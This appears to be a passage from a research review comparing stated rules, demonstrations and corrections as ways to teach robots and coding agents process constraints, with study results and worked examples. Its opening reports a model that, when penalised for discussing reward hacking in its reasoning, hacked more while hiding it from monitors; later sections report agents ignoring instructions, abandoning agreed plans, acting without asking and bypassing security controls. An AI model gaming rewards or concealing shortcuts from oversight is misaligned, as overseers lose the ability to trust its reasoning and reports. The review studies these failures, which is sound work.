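According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might have mistakenly concluded that the penalty was working.

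If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% increase would mean it took 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore seems to exaggerate how far open discussion of shortcuts declined, and it does not reflect the increase in shortcuts.

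In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but shortcuts might have increased even without the penalty as the model learned to earn more reward.

Penalising a model's account of its process does not necessarily correct the process. Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll skip the tests to save time" and then commits untested code. The agent can avoid a penalty based on that sentence by leaving the sentence out, but it can avoid a penalty based on a log of its commands only by running the tests. Leaving the written reasoning unpenalised also keeps it useful to a person or monitoring program looking for shortcuts that the log doesn't make obvious.

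Marking each step of a maths solution also judges written reasoning, but people want that reasoning as well as the answer, since a student needs to see a valid argument. Uesato and colleagues caution, however, that the written steps may not match the model's internal computation. Step marks can teach a model to write valid solutions without showing that it found its answers that way.

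## Studies that compare the channels, and what each costs the user

Most research on conveying constraints tests one channel at a time, on a task chosen to suit it. Comparing a success rate for pushing a robot arm with a compliance rate for rules in a software project therefore reveals little about which channel works better. A few experiments test two or more channels on the same task, but they mostly measure how well the learner did, not whether it kept to a limit along the way, so applying their results to process constraints takes care. Evidence on the burden to users comes largely from other studies, which measure how long people take, how hard the work feels to them, or how often they have to step in.

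### Telling against showing

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared language with demonstration in a two-player online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner could see each object's shape and colour but not its value. Circles gained points, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points, and colour showed the size of the gain or loss. The 20 objects lay in four clusters, and the learner had time to visit only one cluster.

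After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the point values helped the learner. Some teachers typed messages, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. The researchers also varied whether teachers could see the learner's coloured shapes. Teachers who saw only the values knew which objects were good but not what those objects looked like to the learner. The results cover 164 pairs, plus 111 people who played alone for comparison.

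| Help the player received | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None, but the player could see the values | 168 |
| Demonstrations from a teacher who saw only values | 105 |
| Messages from a teacher who saw values and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstrations from a teacher who saw values and shapes | 98 |
| Messages from a teacher who saw only values | 59 |
| None, and the player saw only shapes | 59 |

When teachers could not see the shapes, their messages were no better than having no teacher, while demonstrations worked as well as before. The messages didn't help because these teachers described positions, such as "top left corner is the best", which are little help in a new round with a new layout. Teachers who could see the shapes wrote general statements such as "pink is high positive".

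Demonstrations had a different weakness. If a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner cannot tell whether the teacher chose it for its colour, its shape or both. Sumers and colleagues used the last three rounds to estimate what each learner had come to value. Those who had watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of every colour. Only those who had received messages from a teacher with the full view gave the right extra weight to pink circles, the most valuable objects, although the two groups had nearly equal scores.

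The teachers did little to make their demonstrations clearer. Their scores did not count, so they could have collected a single object to show its value, but most played as well as they could. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, people who knew they were teaching took detours to show which tiles were safe. The eight-second limit in this study may have discouraged such detours.

The game did not test a process constraint. The closest it came was avoiding squares, but this was a soft preference because a learner could make up for a square by collecting more circles. The total score also does not show how often learners failed to avoid squares. The experiment also doesn't show which channel took less effort, because teachers could spend as long as they liked on a message but only eight seconds on a demonstration.

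### Language gains as tasks get harder

People in such experiments already share a language, which gives messages an advantage. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) removed that advantage by using neural networks that had to invent their own code. A teacher network knew how many points each colour and each shape was worth. It sent a student network either a string of ten arbitrary symbols or two examples of good choices. The student then had to pick the best of three objects.

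The researchers made the task harder by raising the number of colours and shapes from three each to six each. In the easiest version, demonstrations worked better than symbols when the points were assigned in ways not used in training. As the number of colours and shapes rose, the students that received symbols kept performing well, while those that received demonstrations got worse.

The number of possible situations may explain this. With three colours and three shapes, a teacher has six facts to convey (such as "red is good"), and there are 84 possible sets of three objects to choose from. With six of each, there are 12 facts but 7,140 sets. A slightly richer message can cover twice as many facts, but two examples now illustrate a far smaller share of the possible sets.

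The result could depend on how much each teacher was allowed to send, because a ten-symbol message may not be equivalent to two demonstrations. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this in the version with four colours and four shapes, where more than two demonstrations made little difference but longer messages kept helping up to about ten symbols.

Language also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher knew the task poorly. When the researchers trained the networks on only a small share of the possible point assignments, the students that relied on demonstrations failed to learn.

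Yu and colleagues' study involved no people, and its "language" was nothing like English. They note, however, that their result agrees with 2023 experiments on people by Sumers and others, in which language was the more effective way to teach difficult tasks.

Together these experiments suggest that language is precise but requires both sides to link the same words to the same things. Demonstration depends less on this shared reference but does not explain the reason for the constraint. If the robot mistakes a games console for a box, a rule about electronics will not protect it. A user who carries a glass around the console gives the robot a safe path to copy even if the robot cannot identify the object.

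This reading extends the results from rewards to constraints, which none of these experiments tested. If it holds, stated rules will mostly fail when the system misidentifies something, and demonstrations will mostly fail when the system misjudges when the constraint applies.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared a wider range of inputs by simulating the person who gives them. The simulation knew the true reward for each task and had access to agents that already did the task well. It produced six kinds of feedback, which correspond roughly to the three channels:

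| Feedback | What the simulated person supplies | Closest channel |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour | Correction (borderline) |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches | Correction (borderline) |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour | Demonstration |
| Correction | An expert's better version of a stretch the agent produced | Correction |
| Description | A score for a group of similar situations and actions | Stated rule |
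| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups | Stated rule |

The researchers generated 10,000 items of each kind for each of ten simulated tasks, which included walking robots, a robot arm and driving. They trained a reward model on each set and then used it to train an agent.

Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added noise to the feedback, reward models based on descriptions also lost less accuracy than those based on ratings and comparisons.

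Averaging the reward models learned from all six kinds matched the best single kind on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes did worse. Adding channels therefore does not guarantee a better result, at least when a system averages what it learned from each.

The success of descriptions is encouraging for stated rules, but the simulation made descriptions unusually easy to give. It sorted behaviour into thousands of groups and calculated the average true reward of each one. No user could do that, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. The comparison also equalised the number of items but not the effort of providing them. Ten thousand demonstrations of 20 seconds each would take a person about 56 hours. The agents were scored on total reward, so an agent could do well overall while crossing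 a limit that mattered.

### What people choose when they can mix

Experiments that assign people to a channel do not show which one they would have picked. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let 104 teachers type whatever they liked after each of ten rounds in a similar collecting game. An automatic classifier sorted the messages into three kinds:

| Kind of feedback | Example | Share of rounds |
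|---|---|---|
| Evaluates what the learner did | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% |
| Describes what is good or bad in general | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% |
| Says what the learner should have done | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

Some rounds contained more than one kind. Descriptions are the closest to stated rules, although they came after the learner had acted. Statements of what the learner should have done are corrections. Evaluation, the most common kind, gives the least information about a constraint. If a user says "good job" after the robot has carried a glass along R2, the robot cannot tell whether the user is pleased about the laptop, the speed or the rug.

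Teachers tended to describe at first and evaluate once the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to describing. So people may offer general statements mainly when something is going wrong. A robot that happens to behave well early on could receive plenty of praise but very few rules.

Specific corrections may be rare only in this game. Describing the ideal path through a field of objects takes many words, but telling a coding agent to restore a file takes three or four.

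In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (2011), Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues let 12 people choose how to teach a simulated drone to find cargo boats and measure their radiation. Participants could demonstrate a procedure, label examples of a concept (such as "cargo boat"), or react to the drone's behaviour with happy or frowning faces. A hidden person controlled the drone, so its ability to learn did not limit how people taught.

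Most participants mixed modes, and the faces were the least used. Demonstrations were spread evenly over the session, while 62.5% of the faces came in the last third and 7.5% in the first. People apparently taught the task first and then used the faces to refine it.

Two earlier pilot studies by the same group are more informative about constraints. In the first, six pairs typed freely while building a wall of blocks in a virtual world, and teachers switched constantly between modes. One teacher told the student, "No, the blocks need to be on the ground, not the top", which both corrects a mistake and states a rule. A system that accepts only one kind of input at a time would lose part of that message.

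In the second pilot, five people taught a small robot to look for treasure. The two whose robot could not reply resorted to step-by-step commands and only occasionally mentioned conditions. The other three had a robot with a few stock replies, such as "I didn't understand", and they asked more questions and ran small tests of its knowledge. Five people are far too few to establish an effect. But people use conditions to say when an instruction applies, so it would be useful to know whether they mention fewer exceptions to a system that never replies.

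### Measuring the burden

Besides timing people, researchers often measure their workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task. The standard version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. Looking at the scales separately is useful because a channel can be physically easy but mentally demanding. The answers are subjective and reflect the whole task as well as the channel, so scores from different experiments can't be compared directly.

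*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version with five scales from 1 to 7, leaving out time pressure. Eight people taught a robot arm three tasks in three ways: guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching), steering it with a joystick, and controlling it with hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The robot then replayed each recording at least three times, except a few that were unsafe to repeat. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

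| Task | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
| Measuring with a probe | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

Guiding the arm by hand was fastest on every task and had the lowest average mental demand, at 1.71, compared with 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. The joystick had the lowest physical demand (1.57) and the best success rate on the simplest task. With eight participants, small differences could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in time are large. Two participants preferred gestures overall. Someone who cannot reach or move the arm may have to use a joystick or gestures.

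All three methods are demonstrations, so the study compares ways of using one channel. It also measured whether the robot could repeat a recording, not whether it had learned a constraint. The instructions included two process constraints, which were to avoid the camera mount and to keep the cable in contact with the fixtures while wrapping it. But a cable task counted as successful if the robot completed at least two loops, so a replay could pass even if the cable had come away from the fixtures. The researchers judged about 4% of the demonstrations unsafe to replay and counted them as failures, but that single figure does not show whether one method produced more of them.

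### When people forget to show the obstacle

An earlier study came closer to measuring missed constraints. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) recruited 34 students with no robotics background to guide a robot's arm. In one condition, the robot recorded the whole movement. In the other, it recorded only the arm positions at which the student said "Record frame" (keyframes) and filled in the movement between them.

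Several tasks included a process constraint, such as not touching other blocks while inserting a block through a hole, or not moving a box while closing it. People who used keyframes often recorded the positions needed to reach the goal but forgot those that would take the arm around an obstacle. They had steered the arm around it, but the robot was not recording at the time. Many noticed the omission only when they watched the robot collide with something, and then gave a second demonstration.

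Other participants left the collision in their demonstrations. The researchers had not told them to avoid collisions, and a robot that hit an obstacle could still reach its goal, which counted as a partial success. These demonstrations failed to convey a tacit constraint, even though people generally expect demonstrations to capture what they cannot say.

The study also had two conditions in which people edited keyframes. In one, they gave a first demonstration and could then move, add or delete individual frames. In the other, they started with a slightly faulty skill that the researchers supplied, such as one that missed its target by a few centimetres. Editing a faulty skill is a form of correction, so this is one of the few studies that compare correction with demonstration on similar tasks.

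| Method | People | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the whole movement | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Demonstrate with keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Demonstrate with keyframes, then edit | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edit a faulty skill | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Correcting the faulty skill had the highest success rate, at 64%. Part of the improvement probably came from practice, because everyone did the two editing conditions last and in the same order. The supplied skill was also nearly right, and a robot's first attempt at a new task may be further off. Of the 22 participants, 12 said starting from the supplied skill made teaching easier, 5 said it made teaching harder, and 5 said it made no difference.

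Recording a whole movement took 19 seconds on average, and recording keyframes took 34. The difference in total effort was probably smaller, because people practised more before recording a whole movement, during which they could not pause to think. They barely practised before 17 of the keyframe sessions but only 4 of the whole-movement sessions. Timing only the final recording can therefore understate the effort of demonstration.

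### How often developers correct coding agents

Users may need to keep correcting a system for as long as they use it, whereas a demonstration has a clear beginning and end. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of this. It collects coding-agent sessions from public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their work. The collection was first released in April 2026 and had more than tripled by September, to almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 projects.

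In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers intervened in about half of all turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Many of the objections were probably about ordinary bugs. The researchers did not separate complaints about broken process constraints from other complaints, and they warn against taking the labels at face value because a language model assigned them. Other results suggest that developers care about how the agent works. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who keeps the same goal throughout a session and repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues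 it. In one session, a developer asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

The step at which an agent finishes its plan and asks to start work makes up 0.1% of all its tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Developers seem to use this chance to object before anything has changed. Checking the plan takes less effort than watching the agent throughout, but developers can only catch breaches that are visible in the plan.

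Users who object often can still miss problems. Developers objected at about the same rate whether or not they left nearly all the coding to the agent, but code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and projects that rely heavily on agents may differ in other ways.

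The developers were early adopters who worked in public, and one company's own project supplied about 16% of the sessions. The sample also lacks sessions in which someone gave up and kept none of the work. Company programmers with stricter rules might object more often or use agents less.

### Do better agents need fewer corrections?

Logs can't easily answer this, because people give harder tasks to better agents. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, held the tasks constant by rebuilding 109 of them from recorded sessions, 48 of which came from SWE-chat. A language model played the original user. After each of the agent's turns, it either stayed silent or sent a message based on what the real user had wanted. The researchers scored the burden as

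number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of milder hints,

averaged over two runs of each task. The seven models ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 63% of tasks, to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, which solved 40%. The correlation between the two measures was −0.92, so the models that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections.

Part of this correlation follows from the study's design, because an agent that leaves work unfinished scores lower and also gives the simulated user more to correct. The size of the difference between models may be more informative than the correlation. The best model solved over 50% more tasks than the worst but needed only about a third less correction, and it still averaged more than one correction per task. Stronger models have appeared since June 2026, so the burden on users is probably lower now.

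The benchmark also shows that a score can miss how the work was done. Wu and colleagues graded the code from the original sessions by the same criteria as the agents' work. About 35% of the goals that code failed to meet were requirements such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining a change to the user. The original developers may have seen the agent do those things, but the final code could not show it.

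A count of corrections leaves out most of the effort they require from the user. It does not include the time spent reading code to find a fault. It also omits the time a person would have to spend watching the agent work, because the simulated user could not interrupt an agent partway through a turn.

### The cost of watching

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied vigilance, the attention a person has to keep up in case something goes wrong. They first sorted 6,623 complaints about how agents carried out delegated work, found in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, into 23 types. Of these complaints, 13.0% were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction and 11.5% were about agents departing from an agreed plan. Another 4.2% were about agents acting on something important without asking, while only 1.2% were about agents asking for permission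 when they should have carried on.

The last two figures are weak evidence that misses are more common than overgeneralisation, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. They are more likely to report an agent that deletes a folder than one that asks an unnecessary question. Unneeded requests for permission can also come from an agent's defaults rather than from a constraint it has applied too broadly.

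The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, each of whom read scenarios for five of the 23 types. Users tended to expect the types they rated as more serious to be less noticeable (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking were both among the types rated most serious and hardest to notice. If those expectations are right, watching an agent closely will catch many minor breaches but may still miss the worst ones.

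The participants may be wrong, since they rated written scenarios and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures in practice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not. This could reflect better knowledge or a selection effect, since people who missed a failure would not know they had experienced it.

Users are equally poor at recalling past failures. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific time an agent had failed them in this way. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types, but after reading the scenarios, at least one participant per type reported having experienced it. Rules based on what users recall going wrong would therefore leave gaps.

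Participants also described how they had responded, or would respond, to each failure. After an agent changed too much, one participant inspected the full list of changes, discarded them all and redid the work by hand. That participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again, so a severity rating may not reflect how much work a failure causes.

Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common lasting response was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. Others restricted its permissions or began to check its work by hand. Many corrections thus end up as stated rules, so the user has to put in the effort to catch the breach and then to write a rule to prevent the next one.

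### What researchers have measured for each channel

The table lists these results and those from experiments on single channels. "Measured directly" means a study measured the quantity for that channel, "inferred" means the evidence comes from a related task, and "untested" means none of these studies measured it. The studies used different tasks and systems, so the table does not rank the channels. No study here taught the same process constraint through all three channels and measured misses, overgeneralisation and burden together.

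| Channel | Misses | Overgeneralisation | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | **Measured directly**, as the share of rules that agents kept in long coding tasks. | **Inferred** from false alarms by checks that software derived from written rules. | **Inferred** for skill, from people's mistakes in temporal logic. **Untested** for the time and workload of writing a rule in ordinary language. |
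| Demonstration | **Inferred** from forgotten obstacles, because Akgun and colleagues did not count collisions separately. | **Measured directly**, as the false constraints that an algorithm learned from people walking around an obstacle. | **Measured directly** by Vanc and colleagues, as the length of demonstrations and the workload people reported. |
| Correction | **Measured directly** with simulated users, as the preferences that agents still broke after earlier corrections. | **Measured directly** for typed feedback that language models applied to irrelevant requests. **Inferred** for pushes, from unintended learning. | **Measured directly** by Baumann and colleagues, as a count of interventions. **Untested** for the workload of watching an agent between corrections. |

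## Choosing and combining channels

The evidence doesn't show which channel is best overall, but a person can still choose sensibly by asking four questions about each constraint. The questions follow from how each channel works and where it has failed, but no experiment has compared people who used these questions with people who didn't.

### Four questions about a constraint

If a person can put a constraint into words, they can give it as a rule in a sentence or two, and the rule will also cover situations that haven't come up yet. If they can't, an interview may help them find the words, but they will probably have to demonstrate something like how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

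Ordinary good behaviour reveals a constraint only if the person comes near the limit it sets and acts differently from someone without the constraint. A user who tidies a folder and deletes nothing may be avoiding deletion, or may have found nothing to delete.

**Can someone see a violation and undo it?** If not, a correction will come too late or not at all.

A correction is enough for a constraint that applies to one task. A constraint that covers many situations and has exceptions needs either a rule that states the exceptions or demonstrations varied enough to show them.

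| Constraint | In words? | Revealed by good behaviour? | Seen and undone? | Scope | Start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion without approval | Yes | No | Often neither | Every file and session | A rule, plus restricted access |
| A gentle grip | Poorly | Yes, if the robot records force | Seen, but a broken glass stays broken | Differs between objects | Demonstrations with several objects |
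| Tests before commit | Yes | Yes, in a log of commands | Seen only in the log, usually reversible | Every edit in the project | A rule, plus an executable check |
| A house style | Partly | Yes, in existing documents | Both, easily | Most documents, with many exceptions | Examples, then corrections |
| No open drinks above electronics | Yes | Only where a device is in the way | Seen, but a spill is permanent | All devices, but only open drinks | A rule, then a demonstration |

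The rule about deletion needs to be backed by restricted access because agents sometimes break clear rules or lose them from context. A less reliable safeguard is enough for "tests before commit", since a developer can usually reverse a bad commit before anyone builds on it. A house style is barely a process constraint, because it shows in the finished text, but it illustrates a case where breaches are easy enough to correct as they appear. For the drink, the rule comes first, and a demonstration can then show how far to one side of a laptop the drink can be and still count as "above" it.

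One demonstration of the grip may not be enough. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points out that a single movement can fit several kinds of physical constraint, and that practised demonstrators may leave out the contacts that would tell them apart. Its robot makes exploratory movements of its own to get the missing information. A robot learning to grip gently should explore with a plastic cup, because finding out how much force a wine glass can withstand means breaking it.

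### Learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences together

Most of these constraints need more than one channel, so the system needs a way to combine channels. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) do this by turning every input into comparisons. They assume that what the person supplies is better than nearby alternatives, which the robot creates by bending the person's path slightly at random.

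| Input | What should score higher | What it should beat |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The whole path the person showed | Slightly altered versions of that path |
| Correction | The stretch of movement as corrected | The robot's original stretch, and altered versions of the correction |
| Preference | The path the person ranked higher | The path the person ranked lower |

A neural network gives each path a score, and the formula of Jeon and colleagues, with β set to 1, turns the scores of each pair into the probability that the better path wins. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training minimises the sum of the penalties over all pairs. If the better path scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31, whereas equal scores give a penalty of 0.69. The robot retrains three such networks after each input, averages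 their scores and plans the path with the highest total. The robot does not need a list of features, so it can learn about a games console even if no designer thought to include a feature for it.

The cleanest test of combining channels is a simulation in which fifteen simulated people each gave a robot arm six inputs to teach it to carry coffee, either around a laptop or low over a table. The arm learned better paths from two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences than from six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. The learning method stayed the same throughout, so the mix explains the gain. Metz and colleagues, by contrast, found that averaging reward models trained separately on six kinds of feedback did not reliably help. Training one model on all the feedback may work better than averaging several, but the tasks also differed.

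The user study is harder to interpret. Fifteen people each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the user, or scooping and pouring. Each person taught their task to four learning algorithms, with six inputs for each. The combined method beat all three alternatives at keeping away from the user. On the other tasks it clearly beat two of them, but not the one that only copied what people showed it. The algorithms differed along with the inputs, so we can't tell how much combining the inputs contributed. Participants thought the combined method learned better, but they did not find giving it feedback significantly easier.

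The robot still learns only a soft preference this way. Mehta and Losey warn that they cannot guarantee safe behaviour unless designers add hard limits to the path-planning step. For the drink, a designer could ban the planner from moving it over electronics and have the planner use the learned scores to choose among the remaining paths.

### Using words to interpret a demonstration

Language can also tell the robot how to read the other inputs. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learns to carry a mug from demonstrations that come with short instructions. Its view of the scene consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of the laptop and the person. For each instruction, a language model marks which numbers matter. With "Stay away from the laptop", those are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. Training then minimises

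misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change.

To measure the second term, the system adds random noise to the numbers marked irrelevant and penalizes the reward model if its output changes. The model therefore can't learn to attribute a detour around the laptop to where the person was standing.

A demonstration can also clarify the user's words. If the user says only "Stay away", the language model compares the user's path with the shortest path between the same points to infer what the user was avoiding. Inverse constraint learning uses the same reasoning to interpret a detour. The language model produced the right clarification 76.4% of the time in tests where the user cared about only one thing.

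Masked IRL was up to 15% better at predicting which of two paths a user would prefer than an earlier method that used the same instructions without marking what mattered, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. The penalty also worked despite the language model's mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues instead deleted the numbers marked "irrelevant", performance suffered because some of them did matter. These results show that adding language helps a robot learn preferences, but none of the measures counted how often the robot crossed a limit. In simulated toy-truck assembly, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*, likewise found that stating constraints such as "dump trucks have a dumper" made learning more data-efficient than using demonstrations alone.

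*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to decide which features the robot considers and demonstrations to decide how much each one counts. Its system, FLEX, makes up to three changes to the features when a user complains. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds a feature for distance to the laptop, widens it to all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven simulated situations, FLEX earned between 91% and 100% of the available reward. A method that could only add features earned 59% when the situation required widening one.

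The user in the drink example needs this widening, since the constraint covers the games console too. But it relies on a language model's common sense, which the paper acknowledges fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone who worries about one laptop only because it holds unsaved work would get needless detours around an old radio.

Words can do the same for a push. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues' *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model listens to what the user says while correcting the robot. It picks out the features the user means, suggests how much to change their weights, and rates its own confidence. At a standard setting, the update for a feature the user mentioned is

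new weight = old weight + (v × change suggested by the push + change suggested by the words) / (v + 1),

where v is the uncertainty about the words. If v is 0.25, the words supply 80% of the change. If v is 4, as it might be for a vague "careful!", the push supplies 80%. Weights for features the user did not mention barely move. So if a user pushes the arm away from a laptop, lowers the cup by accident and says "keep away from the laptop", the robot learns little about height.

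In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts corrected a car by steering and speaking. The car learned what they wanted more accurately from both inputs together than from either alone. Participants ranked the combined version highest, though they did not find it significantly easier to use. With simulated users, speech alone had worked about as well as the combination, so adding steering to speech helped only with real people, who spoke less precisely.

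### Choosing what to ask next

A robot that can ask for help also has to decide which kind of help to request. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, consider four kinds of question. The robot can ask for a demonstration, show an attempt and ask for a correction, show two attempts and ask which is better, or show one and ask whether it is good enough. For each possible question, it predicts the answers it might get and how much they would narrow down the user's preferences on average. It then picks the question with the highest value of

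expected information / log(cost of answering).

In the experiments, a demonstration had a cost of 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a yes-or-no answer 5. Taking the logarithm of the cost reduces these differences, so a demonstration needs to be only about 1.9 times as informative as a yes-or-no answer to be chosen, even though its cost is four times as high.

A robot that chose which type of question to ask each time learned better on average than one that stuck to a single type or a fixed sequence. The advantage was largest when the robot always asked from the same starting point, because a second demonstration from there adds almost nothing. When all types of question were equally demanding to answer, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. Where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions before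 switching. When some types were more demanding than others, it asked many more yes-or-no questions.

All of this was tested only with a simulated teacher that answered perfectly and never got tired. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose the burden values as examples, so the values don't show what people find burdensome. A robot may also request a demonstration because it doesn't know how to do the task, but their score doesn't count this reason. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a baseline that counts both the skill a robot gains from a demonstration and what it learns about preferences.

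### The drink example with all three channels

Bayes' rule shows how the channels add up. Suppose the robot starts with four equally likely hypotheses about which routes are forbidden: none, R1 (over the laptop), R1 and R3 (past the sofa), or every route except R2 (over the rug). It then receives three inputs:

1. The user carries a drink along R2. The robot multiplies each hypothesis by the probability it gave this trip, as calculated earlier, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.
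2. The robot carries a drink along R3, and the user lets it pass. A watching user would do this with probability 0.9 if R3 is allowed and 0.1 if it is forbidden.
3. The user says "not over the laptop", which rules out the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden.

| Forbidden routes | After the demonstration | After the trip past the sofa | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 21% | 0% |
| R1 (the truth) | 24% | 61% | 76% |
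| R1 and R3 | 33% | 9% | 11% |
| Every route but R2 | 34% | 10% | 12% |

The remaining 24% of the probability is on the two surviving false hypotheses. Both forbid R3, so the only doubt left is about the sofa. If the user stayed silent during another trip past it, the probability of the true hypothesis would rise to 97%. A clear "yes, the sofa is fine", or a trip along R3 by the user, would settle the question.

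The 76% is probably too low in one respect, because a user who also minded the sofa might well have mentioned it along with the laptop. If such a user would do so half the time, the probability of the true hypothesis rises to 87%. The 76% is too high in another respect, because the list omits the possibility that the user forbids R1 and R4 (through the hall). Including that as a fifth hypothesis from the start would leave the true hypothesis at 43%, and an answer about the sofa would not help much. Asking "Is the laptop the only thing I should avoid?" would cover both the sofa and the hall. Even then, the robot would know only which routes to take with this drink, and would still need to ask about the games console and the sealed bottle.

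The same numbers measure, in bits, how much information a robot gains from different requests after the first demonstration. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Request after the first demonstration | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Ask "May I go past the sofa?" and get a reliable answer | 0.91 bits |
| Go past the sofa and see whether the user objects | 0.47 bits |
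| Ask "May I go over the laptop?" and get a reliable answer | 0.41 bits |
| Ask for another demonstration of the same trip | 0.39 bits |

Expected information favors asking about the sofa, because the robot is already fairly sure about the laptop. But a mistake about the laptop could destroy it, which is worse than the detour a mistake about the sofa would cause. Expected information doesn't reflect that difference, and neither do the costs that Fitzgerald and colleagues use, which measure only the effort of answering.

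### Which channel to use first

Changing the order of the three inputs would not change the final percentages, but it could change what happens before the robot has received all three. The trip past the sofa raises the chance that nothing is forbidden from 8% to 21%, because it counts against the hypotheses that forbid the most. In this order, the robot becomes more likely to consider the laptop route just before the user mentions the laptop, whereas if the user stated the rule first, it would never consider that route.

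Where harm can't be undone, the rule should come first, along with any restriction on access. This advice comes from reasoning, as researchers who have studied order have mostly been concerned with efficient learning. Mehta and Losey collected demonstrations, then corrections, then preferences, citing an earlier proof that a robot should gather input such as demonstrations before asking questions. That order makes sense for a house style, and for the gentle grip if the robot practises on something unbreakable.

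The choice also depends on how well the system already performs. In Mehta and Losey's user study, people teaching two of the rival algorithms could either correct part of the robot's movement or demonstrate the whole task again. They kept demonstrating because the robot was still so far off after two demonstrations. Corrections are worth giving once the behaviour is nearly right, and a correction the user has to repeat is a good candidate for a rule.

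### Reading the constraint back

Before relying on a constraint, a system can tell the user what it has inferred. For a rule about where drinks can go, it might say, "I'll keep open drinks away from all electronics, including the console. Sealed bottles can go anywhere. Is that right?" This states the limit, how broadly the system reads it, and an exception, so the user can object to each. This format is based on reasoning, but researchers have tested parts of the idea.

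In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot works out what it is unsure about from how much each feature varies between demonstrations. For example, if the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the user was probably attending to the tilt and not to the laptop. The user may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to think about both at once. The robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It then relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

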